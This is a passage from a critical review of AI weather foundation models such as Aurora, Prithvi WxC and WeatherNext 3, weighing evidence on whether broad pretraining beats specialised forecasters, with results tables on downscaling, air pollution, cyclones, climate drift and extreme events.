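Doubling the network therefore cuts the loss by about 2 per cent, and cutting the loss by 10 per cent takes about 50 times as many weights. The gain from size is small compared with the 54 per cent gain on air pollution, but an improvement of a few per cent on all variables can justify a new version of a forecasting system.

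The idea of pretraining on simulations predates Aurora. In *ClimaX*, Nguyen, Brandstetter and colleagues (2023) credit Stephan Rasp and Nils Thuerey with being the first to get good AI forecasts several days ahead by pretraining on climate simulations. Simulations were appealing because the observed record gains only one year of data annually, while CMIP6, an international archive of climate simulations, holds runs of about 100 models from 49 groups. ClimaX extended the approach from forecasting to several tasks. Nguyen and colleagues report that accuracy improved with more pretraining datasets, larger networks and finer grids, and that one pretrained model could then learn tasks involving unfamiliar variables and time ranges.

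ClimaX was competitive with ECMWF's physical model on the first WeatherBench benchmark and set the best results of its time on ClimateBench, which tests projections of future climate. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with two convolutional networks, a ResNet and a U-Net. These differ from ClimaX in design as well as in pretraining, so a lead over them could come from either or both. The experiments they label as ablations vary the fine-tuning rather than the pretraining, for example by adapting the model to each variable separately or to all of them at once.

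### Forecasters without the label

Comparing weather foundation models with task-specific models requires deciding which are which, and researchers disagree. *Foundation Models for Weather and Climate Data Understanding* (2023), a survey, classes FourCastNet as a foundation model. A later survey, *Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Weather Prediction* (2025), names four foundation models: ClimaX, Aurora, Prithvi WxC and W-MAE, a masked autoencoder for weather data. Cao and colleagues list FourCastNet and GraphCast in a table of weather foundation models, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe forecasters like GraphCast as typically designed for specific tasks and use FourCastNet as a baseline trained from scratch.

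The definitions do not clearly separate weather foundation models from other forecasters. *MAUSAM* defines a weather foundation model as one whose architecture allows fine-tuning for other weather tasks. This would include most forecasters, because almost any neural network can be given a new output layer and trained further. Lehmann and colleagues find that broad pretraining data is the most common feature of models called foundation models. ClimaX and Aurora have it, while GraphCast, FuXi and FourCastNet learned mainly from ERA5. This criterion is easier to apply, but breadth is a matter of degree, because ERA5 alone contains more than 40 years of global weather for many variables.

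In practice, little separates the two groups, as GraphCast illustrates. Google DeepMind trained it on decades of ERA5 data to predict one six-hour step, then continued training on sequences of up to three days. For operational use, it fine-tuned a version on ECMWF's own analyses. Researchers in satellite mapping would call the first phase pretraining and the last adaptation. The amount of computation is similar too. According to Cao and colleagues' table, GraphCast trained for 28 days on 32 Google TPU chips, or about 21,500 chip-hours, while Aurora's main pretraining run took roughly 13,800 GPU-hours. The two kinds of chip differ in speed, but the supposedly task-specific model was clearly not small or quick to train.

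Bodnar and colleagues compared Aurora with GraphCast on a 0.25-degree grid, counting each combination of variable, height and lead time as one target. Aurora matched or beat GraphCast on 94 per cent of the targets. Its largest gains, up to 40 per cent, were in the upper atmosphere, where GraphCast is known to be weak, and it gained 10 to 15 per cent at some short and long lead times. The two models were closest in the lower atmosphere two to three days ahead, which is as far ahead as GraphCast's training sequences went. GraphCast was slightly better on humidity at many levels up to five days ahead.

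Aurora also beat ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System on most targets at this resolution. That system is a physical model that isn't trained on an archive the way a network is, so the result is evidence about the usefulness of AI forecasting but not about the value of pretraining.

Aurora's lead over GraphCast is consistent with a benefit from diverse data, but the models differ in many other ways. Aurora is a transformer, whereas GraphCast is a graph network, which passes information along the links of a mesh covering the globe. Aurora also has 1.3 billion weights, about 35 times as many as GraphCast's 37 million. If the relationship between size and loss found for Aurora held across both designs, the difference in size alone would lower the loss by about 9 per cent, close to many of the gains in the comparison. That figure is only a rough guide, because the relationship comes from one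 family of networks and may not transfer. Still, it is large enough that nobody can attribute the lead to the pretraining data without the controlled experiment on data mixtures.

### Three tasks under one procedure

Cao and colleagues provide the broadest set of controls. Their paper is mainly about a fine-tuning method, but they also trained Aurora's network from random weights on all three of their tasks, using the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes through the data as for the fully fine-tuned model. They did the same with the larger Prithvi WxC on rainfall. The table shows variables and lead times where pretraining helped by different amounts. All measures are errors, so lower is better.

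| Network and task | From scratch | Pretrained, fully fine-tuned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, downscaling, 500-hPa geopotential (RMSE, m²/s²) | 99.8 | 35.8 | 64% |
| Aurora, downscaling, temperature at 850 hPa (RMSE, °C) | 1.192 | 0.836 | 30% |
| Aurora, downscaling, eastward wind (RMSE, m/s) | 1.126 | 0.882 | 22% |
| Aurora, rainfall in China at 24 hours (SEEPS) | 0.578 | 0.452 | 22% |
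| Aurora, rainfall in China at 36 hours (SEEPS) | 0.660 | 0.542 | 18% |
| Aurora, ensemble post-processing, 500-hPa geopotential (CRPS) | 80.9 | 73.8 | 9% |
| Aurora, ensemble post-processing, eastward wind (CRPS) | 0.847 | 0.838 | 1% |
| Prithvi WxC, rainfall in China at 12 hours (SEEPS) | 0.435 | 0.398 | 9% |
| Prithvi WxC, rainfall in China at 36 hours (SEEPS) | 0.630 | 0.604 | 4% |

Pretraining helped far more in downscaling than in post-processing, even though downscaling had more training data, so scarce data alone does not explain where pretraining helps. Downscaling has ten years of six-hourly states, or about 14,600 examples, while post-processing has two dates a week from 1998 to 2015, or about 1,900. Cao and colleagues suggest that post-processing is too different from Aurora's pretraining. In pretraining, the network learned to move one state of the atmosphere forward in time,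 but in post-processing it has to correct the mean and spread of ten forecasts.

There is also less to gain from post-processing. The raw ensemble has a CRPS of 0.889 for eastward wind. The network trained from scratch reduced it to 0.847, achieving about 80 per cent of the pretrained model's improvement. When the input is already a good forecast, most of the remaining error may be unpredictable, and neither more data nor better starting weights would remove it. On 500-hPa geopotential, the scratch model was worse than the raw ensemble (80.9 against 78.2), so pretraining did prevent a failure on that variable.

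The effect of pretraining on Chinese rainfall also depended on the model. At 12 hours it reduced Aurora's error by 35 per cent and Prithvi WxC's by 9 per cent. Cao and colleagues point out that Prithvi WxC's pretraining data are less similar to their tasks. Prithvi WxC was pretrained on MERRA-2, NASA's reanalysis, while Aurora's pretraining included ERA5, which Cao and colleagues used for both the rainfall and downscaling tasks. Part of Aurora's gain may therefore come from having already learned ERA5's patterns, including its biases, which would help less with a target from another source.

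The two models differed in more than their pretraining. When both were trained from scratch, Prithvi WxC was better than Aurora at 12 hours (0.435 against 0.470), so its design or size suited the task at least as well. When both were pretrained and then fine-tuned, Aurora was much better (0.304 against 0.398). Pretraining reversed the ranking, so a user choosing between foundation models should probably consider how similar the pretraining data is to their task before comparing the number of weights.

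Another weakness of the downscaling comparison is that Cao and colleagues tested on 2017 and 2018, while Aurora's pretraining data include ERA5 up to 2020. The pretrained network had therefore already trained on the weather of the test period, at a finer resolution than the task requires, while the network trained from scratch had not. Aurora is unlikely to have memorised individual days, since it processed millions of examples from many sources. But a test on years after 2020 would remove the doubt, and the 64 per cent gain on geopotential is large enough to justify this test.

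### Whether a smaller network would do

These experiments give good evidence that pretraining helps a network with a billion weights or more, especially when the task's data cover a short period and resemble the pretraining data. They give much less evidence about small networks designed for one task. Cao and colleagues did include five smaller designs trained from scratch, with between 20 million and 315 million weights: a U-Net, a ResNet, a vision transformer, FourCastNet and ClimaX's design. The fully fine-tuned Aurora beat all of them on each of the five variables reported for downscaling.

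The downscaling results suggest that these baselines were poorly trained. Each network learns to correct a simple interpolation of the coarse map onto a finer grid. For temperature at 850 hPa, the interpolation alone had an error of 1.44 °C, but the errors of the five networks ranged from 1.49 to 2.14 °C, so all five made the map less accurate.

One likely cause is the shared training procedure, which used a single learning rate of 0.0007 for every design. The task also required each network to sharpen 68 variables together. Cao and colleagues argue that pretraining is valuable here because a network trained from scratch must learn how all the variables relate to one another. That argument is reasonable for someone who needs all 68, but a user who only wants temperature could train a small network on that variable and choose its learning rate on validation data. This comparison does not measure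 how close such a network would come to Aurora.

The rainfall task is a better test because the U-Net trained from scratch matched the scratch version of Aurora at 12 hours, with about a sixtieth of the weights. The fully fine-tuned Aurora beat the U-Net by 35 per cent at 12 hours, 24 per cent at 24 hours and 21 per cent at 36 hours. A better-tuned U-Net might close some of the gap, but this is the strongest result in these experiments for pretraining against a specialised type of network.

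Regional forecasting has the same problem with baselines. *From Global to Local* (2026) uses Aurora's features to produce detailed local maps for the United States. It scores the maps against HRRR, the US weather service's 3-kilometre regional model, and HadISD, an archive of weather station measurements. One of its baselines is FSRCNN, a small network originally designed to sharpen photographs. The table gives errors for air temperature and for the eastward wind near the surface.

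| Method | Temperature, against HRRR | Temperature, against stations | Wind, against HRRR | Wind, against stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5, smoothly interpolated | 2.35 | 1.72 | 1.86 | 1.81 |
| Best Aurora-based version against HRRR | 1.64 | 2.01 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| FSRCNN | 3.96 | 5.87 | 2.08 | 2.21 |

FSRCNN was worse than interpolation in every column, so beating it does not mean much. The Aurora-based model beat interpolation on wind under both references. On temperature, it was better than interpolation when measured against HRRR but worse when measured against the stations, so the HRRR comparison alone would have shown a 30 per cent improvement. A model that learns to imitate HRRR can also learn HRRR's temperature biases, which ground measurements would reveal.

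Researchers can separate the value of pretrained features from the value of weather information with a few inexpensive controls. *From Weather to Enhanced Weathering* (2026) applies such a design to a method of removing carbon dioxide from the air, in which farmers spread crushed rock on their fields. The measurements are scarce, with only about 4,200 training rows from treated soils in each round of testing, and the weather affects how fast the rock dissolves. The main model receives features from a weather foundation model such as Aurora 1.5. The other versions keep the same training procedure and change one thing:

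- Raw ERA5 variables replace the foundation model's features, which measures what the pretrained encoder adds.
- ERA5 rows shuffled between samples replace the correct ones, which keeps realistic values but removes any useful information about the site's weather.
- An automated search over conventional machine-learning methods replaces the neural network, to check whether the task needs deep learning at all.

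Lehmann and colleagues' study of potential evaporation lacked the first control, and three ordinary weather fields might have been enough there. The control would also suit air pollution. Researchers could give a small network the weather variables that Aurora forecasts, train it on the same 3,400 pollution states and compare its errors with those of the fine-tuned model.

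## Weather forecasts scored against operational systems

Agencies that warn people about smog, high seas or hurricanes already have forecasts, usually from physics-based models, and would first want to know whether a new model does better. Bodnar and colleagues compared Aurora with the operational systems for air pollution, ocean waves, cyclone tracks and ordinary weather. Other groups have since tested the released model on later years and against direct measurements.

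### Aurora against the systems in service

For air pollution, the baseline is CAMS, the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service, which adds the chemistry of gases and particles to ECMWF's weather model and needs about ten times as much computing as that model alone. For waves, the baseline is ECMWF's wave model, HRES-WAM. For cyclones, Bodnar and colleagues used the official track forecasts of seven agencies, including the US National Hurricane Center, whose staff compare several models before predicting a storm's path.

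| Task | Compared with | Test period | Reference | Targets on which Aurora matched or beat its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, up to 5 days | CAMS forecast | May to November 2022 | CAMS analysis | 74% |
| Ocean waves, up to 10 days | HRES-WAM forecast | 2022 | HRES-WAM analysis | 86% |
| Cyclone tracks, up to 5 days | Seven agencies | 2022 and 2023 | Recorded storm positions | 100% |

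At a grid spacing of 0.1 degrees, Aurora beat the best physics-based forecasts of ordinary weather on 92 per cent of targets. Its losses on pollution and waves were mostly small, with an error within 20 per cent of the rival system's on at least 95 per cent of targets. Each hour of a pollution forecast takes Aurora about 1.1 seconds on one GPU, so a five-day forecast takes just over two minutes. Bodnar and colleagues estimate that this is roughly 50,000 times faster than CAMS.

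These percentages show how often one forecast beats another but not by how much, and they weight every variable at every height equally. Aurora forecasts five gases at many heights but only three size classes of particles, all at the surface. The 74 per cent therefore mostly describes gases well above the ground, while air-quality warnings usually depend on the particles.

The reference data in the first two rows come from the competing operational system, and using them can favor either forecast. An analysis starts from a short run of the physical model, so a 12-hour CAMS forecast resembles the CAMS analysis partly because the same model produced both. That may be why CAMS beat Aurora on every gas in the lower atmosphere at 12 hours. At longer lead times the comparison may favor Aurora instead, because Bodnar and colleagues trained it to reproduce that analysis, including any systematic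 errors in it.

The cyclone comparison avoids this problem, because a storm's recorded position doesn't depend on either forecast. In the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, Aurora's track errors were 6 per cent smaller than the official forecast's at one day and 20 to 25 per cent smaller at two to five days. In July 2023 it correctly predicted four days ahead that Typhoon Doksuri would make landfall in the northern Philippines, while an official forecast predicted that the storm would pass over Taiwan. However, Bodnar and colleagues note that some individual models available to forecasters also beat the official forecast at times. They scored only the track, not wind strength.

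### A year of PM2.5 forecasts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Global and regional performance of the aurora foundation model*, tested the released air-quality version of Aurora on surface PM2.5 (particles less than 2.5 micrometres across) throughout 2025. They ran 73 five-day forecasts, starting one from the CAMS analysis every five days. They scored these and the CAMS forecasts against the CAMS analysis and measurements from 3,540 monitoring stations in North America, Europe, East Asia and India.

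Measured against the CAMS analysis, the CAMS forecast had a lower error (RMSE divided by the average concentration) than Aurora at every lead time. Aurora's error grew more slowly, by 0.0024 per hour compared with 0.0033 for CAMS, so the gap narrowed by about 0.1 between 12 hours and five days. Aurora had the smaller average bias for the first three days. It tended to forecast too much PM2.5 worldwide, while CAMS tended to forecast too little.

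This result is weaker than Aurora's 2022 scores would suggest. One reason may be that PM2.5 is harder for Aurora than the gases that dominate the 74 per cent. Another is that the fine-tuning data end in 2022. CAMS changes often, so the model was probably reproducing an outdated version of the CAMS analysis.

Aurora compares better when scored against station measurements. In northern, central and eastern China, its error on the average daily concentration was 0.25, between the CAMS forecast (0.26) and the CAMS analysis (0.24). Its average bias at individual stations was the smallest, at 3.7 micrograms per cubic metre against 5.0 for the CAMS forecast. A difference of 0.01 is too small to rank the two forecasts, but Aurora, which runs in minutes, did at least about as well as a model that needs far more computation.

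Annual averages can hide large seasonal errors. In Europe, Aurora forecast 30 per cent too little PM2.5 from January to March and 28 per cent too much from July to September, errors that would nearly cancel over a year. In East Asia, its PM2.5 forecasts were 54 per cent too high in summer.

Aurora also tended to underestimate the highest concentrations, and its global maps varied less from place to place than the CAMS maps. Training on average error often produces smooth forecasts like these. Suppose a smoke plume of 100 micrograms will reach one of two towns, and nobody can tell which. A forecaster who picks one town at random is right half the time and wrong about both towns the other half, for an RMSE of 71. Forecasting 50 for both towns lowers the RMSE to 50 but will never trigger a warning set at 75. A physical model usually predicts one outcome, so a comparison based on RMSE can favour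 a network that averages the possible outcomes.

Despite the blurring, Aurora did well during a severe haze over northern and eastern China in December 2025. At most times it was closer than either CAMS product to both the average and the highest station reading. However, this was a single episode, and Li and colleagues compared Aurora only with physics-based products. They mention AI-GAMFS, a machine-learning system built to forecast aerosols, but did not test it. Comparing Aurora with it would show whether a weather foundation model was the best starting point for this task.

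### Station measurements during the monsoon

*MAUSAM* compared Aurora with six other AI forecasters: FourCastNet, its later version SFNO, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS. The researchers scored temperature and wind forecasts for India in 2022 against both 458 weather stations and ERA5. All seven models' errors were 15 to 45 per cent larger against the stations than against ERA5.

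Part of that gap is unavoidable. A station measures one spot, while a forecast on a 28-kilometre grid gives an average over hills, fields and towns, so even a perfect forecast of the average would miss the station's reading. The rest is error that a comparison with ERA5 does not show. Every model except Aurora scored best against ERA5, which all of them had trained on. Aurora, which had trained on a wider mixture of data, scored best against ECMWF's operational forecasts.

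The seven models were scored against the same stations, so this test comes closer than the CAMS comparison to showing whether a foundation model beats networks built for forecasting. AIFS and Aurora had the smallest temperature errors, FourCastNet and GraphCast were best on east–west wind, and AIFS was best on north–south wind. The researchers judged AIFS the most consistent overall, with GraphCast and GenCast also strong. Broad pretraining therefore gave Aurora no general advantage in India, although the models also differ in size and design.

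*MAUSAM* also measured how much energy the winds carry at each scale, from continent-sized patterns down to small ones. Aurora's seven- and ten-day forecasts had too little energy in the large patterns and too much in the small ones, a physical fault that RMSE would not reveal directly.

### WeatherNext and the hurricane seasons

Google DeepMind and Google Research develop WeatherNext, which the US National Hurricane Center has used since the 2025 season. WeatherNext Cyclones is a version trained for storms. Forecasters used to rely on coarse global models for a storm's track and on detailed regional models for its strength. WeatherNext Cyclones predicts both, along with the extent of the winds, from data on a 28-kilometre grid. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), its training data were nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms.

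On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model gained more than a day of lead time over other leading models in forecasting track, strength and wind extent, so its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as their two-day ones. According to Google DeepMind, how the model forecasts strength so well on such a coarse grid is an open research question.

Forecasts issued before a storm are more convincing than historical tests, and the 2025 season provided some such forecasts. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* reports that the model predicted Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening and its landfall in Jamaica, where it struck as a Category 5 storm on 28 October 2025. Forecasters used the model in issuing an early warning. For the 2026 season, Google raised the number of scenarios per storm from 50 to 1,000 to capture rare outcomes. The 2026 Atlantic season ended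 on 30 November, and the Center will probably publish official scores in 2027, since its verification report on 2025 came out in 2026.

### Forecasting from raw observations

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader model that Google released in September 2026. Earlier AI forecasters started from an analysis. A new analysis arrives every six hours, and the latest one available is between 6 and 12 hours old. WeatherNext 3 also takes in images from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and send pictures continuously. At 14:00 UTC, for example, the newest analysis is from 06:00, but the newest mosaic of satellite images is from 13:00. The model combines the mosaics from 08:00 to 13:00 with a two-hour ECMWF forecast from the 06:00 analysis, and it repeats this every hour. Hourly updates gave its rainfall forecasts two to three hours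 more lead time than those of an otherwise identical model that updates every six hours.

Observations also serve as training targets. The model predicts temperature and dewpoint (a measure of humidity) at weather stations, ships and buoys, given each site's height and whether it is on land or sea. Rasp and colleagues kept 5 per cent of the land stations out of training and tested the model on them. At short lead times, its temperature errors were up to 30 per cent lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40 per cent lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

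However, raw observations have gaps, and the first versions of the model had strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some polar seas, where stations are rare. Rasp and colleagues reduced these biases by adding values from ERA5 or ECMWF's system at 2,000 random locations per hour. In those regions, the model still depends on the analysis data it was meant to do without.

WeatherNext 3 produces 64 forecasts from each start, and its training discourages the blurring in the smoke example. For each target *y*, the network makes two forecasts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with different random noise. The loss, a form of CRPS, is

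loss = ½ (|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|) − ½ |*x*₁ − *x*₂|

The last term lowers the loss when forecasts differ from each other. If both forecasts give each town 50 micrograms, the loss is 50. If each forecast places the plume over one town at random, the average loss is 50 − 25 = 25, so predicting distinct outcomes now scores better than averaging them. As side effects, individual forecasts show faint hexagonal patterns from the model's internal mesh, and station temperatures jump at the six-hour boundaries between steps.

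The rainfall results also depend heavily on the reference data. The model's largest reduction in CRPS relative to WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's ensemble was about 60 per cent when scored against IMERG, a NASA satellite product that was among its training targets. The largest reduction was 30 per cent against US ground radar and 10 per cent against rain gauges, neither of which the model had trained on. These figures are for an output that the developers trained on their own rainfall estimates, but all the outputs share one network, so some of the 60 per cent may come from learning IMERG's particular way of estimating rain.

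### Was WeatherNext pretrained broadly?

WeatherNext 3 is hard to classify as either a foundation model or a forecaster. Its developers trained it in ten stages, which the table groups by purpose.

| Purpose of the stages | Training steps | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting on a 1-degree grid | 500,000 | All |
| Forecasting on a 0.25-degree grid | 32,000 | All |
| Adding cyclone forecasts | 5,000, then 20,000 | New outputs only, then all |
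| Adding a 0.1-degree grid | 8,000 | All |
| Practising sequences of up to eight forecast steps | 10,000 | All |
| Adding weather-station forecasts | 16,000 | New outputs only |

WeatherNext 3 is best described as a specialised forecaster built with foundation-model methods, because its developers chose the final tasks before training began and all of them are weather forecasts. Rasp and colleagues call the early stages of training pretraining, and the station outputs come from a small new part trained on a frozen network, which is the standard way to adapt a foundation model. The training data are also varied, with ERA5 from 1959, ECMWF's recent analyses and forecasts, satellite images and two rainfall products.

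Training the two copies of the network that make up the task-specific model took about 120,000 chip-hours (13.7 chip-years) on two generations of Google's processors. Aurora's main pretraining run took about a ninth as many GPU-hours. The chips differ, so the comparison is approximate, but the task-specific model probably used several times more computation than Aurora, the foundation model.

### Current standings

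Rasp and colleagues compared WeatherNext 3 with the second version of ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, on live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3's errors in the upper atmosphere were about 10 per cent lower on average over the first week. Its lead was larger at the surface, but part of that came from how the two groups convert data between grids. Rasp and colleagues acknowledge that six weeks in one season is a short test.

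A public leaderboard can run for longer and score every group's forecasts the same way. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* uses an open toolkit to rank AI and physics-based models on their live forecasts, and updates the scores daily. Live scoring prevents models from being tested on weather they trained on, a common flaw. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) cites Brightband's live evaluations as showing that WeatherNext 3 was the most accurate global model at its launch on 3 September.

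WindBorne Systems, a weather company, made the same claim for its own model a few months earlier. Its *What's New in WeatherMesh-6* reports errors up to 38 per cent lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based system and up to 32 per cent lower than those of AIFS from July 2025 to March 2026. These figures are the largest gains on any variable, so they are not comparable with WeatherNext 3's average of 10 per cent. The test period ended before ECMWF released the second version of AIFS ENS in May 2026.

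### What a win over a physical model shows

ECMWF has run AIFS alongside its physics-based system since February 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), AIFS is more accurate than the physical system on most variables, with errors 5 to 15 per cent lower in the medium range. ECMWF built AIFS to forecast the weather, rather than as a general model that users adapt to air quality or waves, so a specialised network can also beat the physics-based system.

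Let *E* stand for a forecast's error. The lead of a pretrained model over a physical one splits into two parts:

*E*(physical) − *E*(pretrained) = [*E*(physical) − *E*(specialised)] + [*E*(specialised) − *E*(pretrained)]

The first bracket is the gain from replacing equations with a network trained for the task. Only the second measures the benefit of the foundation-model approach. Suppose the physical model's error is 100, the specialised network's is 88 and the pretrained model's is 90. The pretrained model beats the physical model by 10, but the second bracket is 88 − 90 = −2, so the specialised network would be the better choice.

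Bodnar and colleagues compared their pretrained network with the same network trained from scratch. Pretraining improved its air pollution forecasts so much that, without it, the network would probably have lost to CAMS on most targets. So this billion-weight design probably needed pretraining to compete, though a smaller network designed for pollution might have managed without it.

Aurora and WeatherNext Cyclones both beat the cyclone forecasts they were tested against, but they are hard to compare directly because the tests used different years and different rivals. WeatherNext Cyclones was also trained directly on storm records, and it predicts wind strength, which Bodnar and colleagues did not test for Aurora. An agency that needs to forecast hurricane strength therefore has better evidence for WeatherNext Cyclones, the specialised model.

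### Half a century of changing climate

Rasp and colleagues trained the version of WeatherNext 3 now in service on data up to 30 June 2026, partly to include output from the new version of ECMWF's system introduced in May. Without retraining, a network gradually loses accuracy as the weather moves away from its training data.

*Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate* tested how well a network with Aurora's design and 1.3 billion weights forecasts years after its training period. The researchers trained it on ERA5 data for 1959 to 1968, on a 1.5-degree grid, and then ran it through 1969 to 2022 in order. When they kept its weights fixed, the mean squared error of its near-surface temperature forecasts rose from about 0.30 to 0.37, equivalent to a typical error growing from 0.55 to 0.61 °C. Errors were larger in years whose temperatures differed more from the 1959–1968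 record (correlation 0.84).

The researchers appear to have trained a new network. Starting from Aurora's public weights would have spoiled the test, because Microsoft pretrained them on data that include ERA5 up to 2020. The researchers' network cuts maps into patches of 2 by 2 grid points, while Aurora's patches are 4 by 4, so the public model's input and output layers would not fit. They also list about 576 GPU-hours for training on the ten early years. The rise in error also suggests a new network, since one that had already learned from recent decades should not do worse on them.

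That makes the test clean, but the network lacked Aurora's broad pretraining. It learned from about 14,600 six-hourly states in a single dataset, while the public model processed 4.8 million examples from ten datasets. The experiment measures how the skill of a network trained on a short, old record declines over time. Broad pretraining might slow the decline, but testing that would require pretraining on varied data that all predate the test years.

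The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because temperatures and errors both rose over the 54 years, and any two quantities with a trend will correlate. ERA5 changed over the period too, as satellites supplied far more observations from the late 1970s onwards. The strength of the relationship varied a good deal across seven other variables.

The researchers' remedy is to keep adjusting the model as each forecast's outcome becomes known. They leave the pretrained weights *W* alone and use

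*W*′ = *W* + *UAV*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* are fixed sets of 128 directions in which small changes had most affected past forecasts, and *A* is a small matrix updated after every forecast. This resembles LoRA, except that training chooses *U* and *V* beforehand. They also keep a running average *b* of the recent error *r* at each grid point:

new *b* = (1 − α) × old *b* + α × *r*

They set α so that an error's influence halves every seven days, which gives each day's error a weight of about 9 per cent. A separate number for each variable controls how much of *b* to add to the forecast. The table shows mean squared errors for six-hour forecasts over the whole period.

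| Variable | Frozen model | Running average of errors only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature near the surface | 0.327 | 0.258 | 0.252 |
| 500-hPa geopotential | 1,410 | 623 | 582 |
| Eastward wind at 850 hPa | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.354 |

The running average alone produced more than 90 per cent of the improvement on temperature and geopotential, so most of the frozen model's excess error on these variables was a steady regional bias. Forecasting centres have corrected such biases with simple statistics for decades. The running average made wind forecasts worse, and the full method improved them by less than 1 per cent.

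Some of the improvement has little to do with climate change. In the earliest test years, when the climate had barely changed, the adapted model already had a lower temperature error, about 0.25 against 0.30. By the end of the record the gap had grown to about 0.12, so climate change and the other shifts since 1969 account for somewhat more than half of the final gap.

### Events outside the record

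Gradual warming shifts the average, but a record-breaking storm or downpour lies beyond anything in the archive. The equations in a physical model apply to winds of any speed, even unrecorded ones, while a network has to extrapolate from weaker winds. *MAUSAM* cites earlier studies that found AI models underestimated wind speeds in cyclones and forecast Category 5 storms and extreme rainfall less well.

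Its own rainfall test, which compared GraphCast, GenCast and AIFS with Indian rain gauges, found a similar weakness. All three forecast the national total well one day ahead, but they tended to predict light rain too often and heavy rain too rarely. In Kerala they missed the extreme rainfall of late July 2022. AIFS came closest to the gauges on the heaviest rain. GraphCast had the lowest average error one day ahead but forecast too little extreme rain in all four regions, so a user who chose a model by average error would have picked a poor one for flood warnings.

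The leading models' own tests do not cover such extreme events. Rasp and colleagues scored WeatherNext 3 on whether six-hour rainfall would exceed thresholds of up to only 4 millimetres, because heavier rain was too rare to score reliably, and left extreme rainfall to future work. They also found that the model's cyclone forecasts varied too little from one another, possibly because the larger network had overfitted the storm records. This is a serious fault for rare storms, since an ensemble that is too narrow may leave out the worst case.

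Successful forecasts of famous storms do not show that a model can forecast unprecedented events. Melissa was among the strongest Atlantic hurricanes, but Hurricane Patricia had faster winds in 2015, and a network trained on global storm records would have had Patricia in its training data. Bodnar and colleagues' case studies of a 2022 sandstorm in Iraq and Typhoon Nanmadol likewise show only that Aurora can forecast severe events.

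A cleaner test would remove every storm above a chosen strength from the training data, retrain the network and test it on the removed storms. Aurora would be an interesting model to test this way because its training data include simulations, which can contain storms stronger than any observed. Researchers could train one version with those simulated storms and one without, to see whether broad pretraining data can make up for the lack of extremes that have not happened yet. *RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around extreme events and operational conditions, partly because most existing benchmarks rely on reanalyses such as ERA5, which are available only after a delay.
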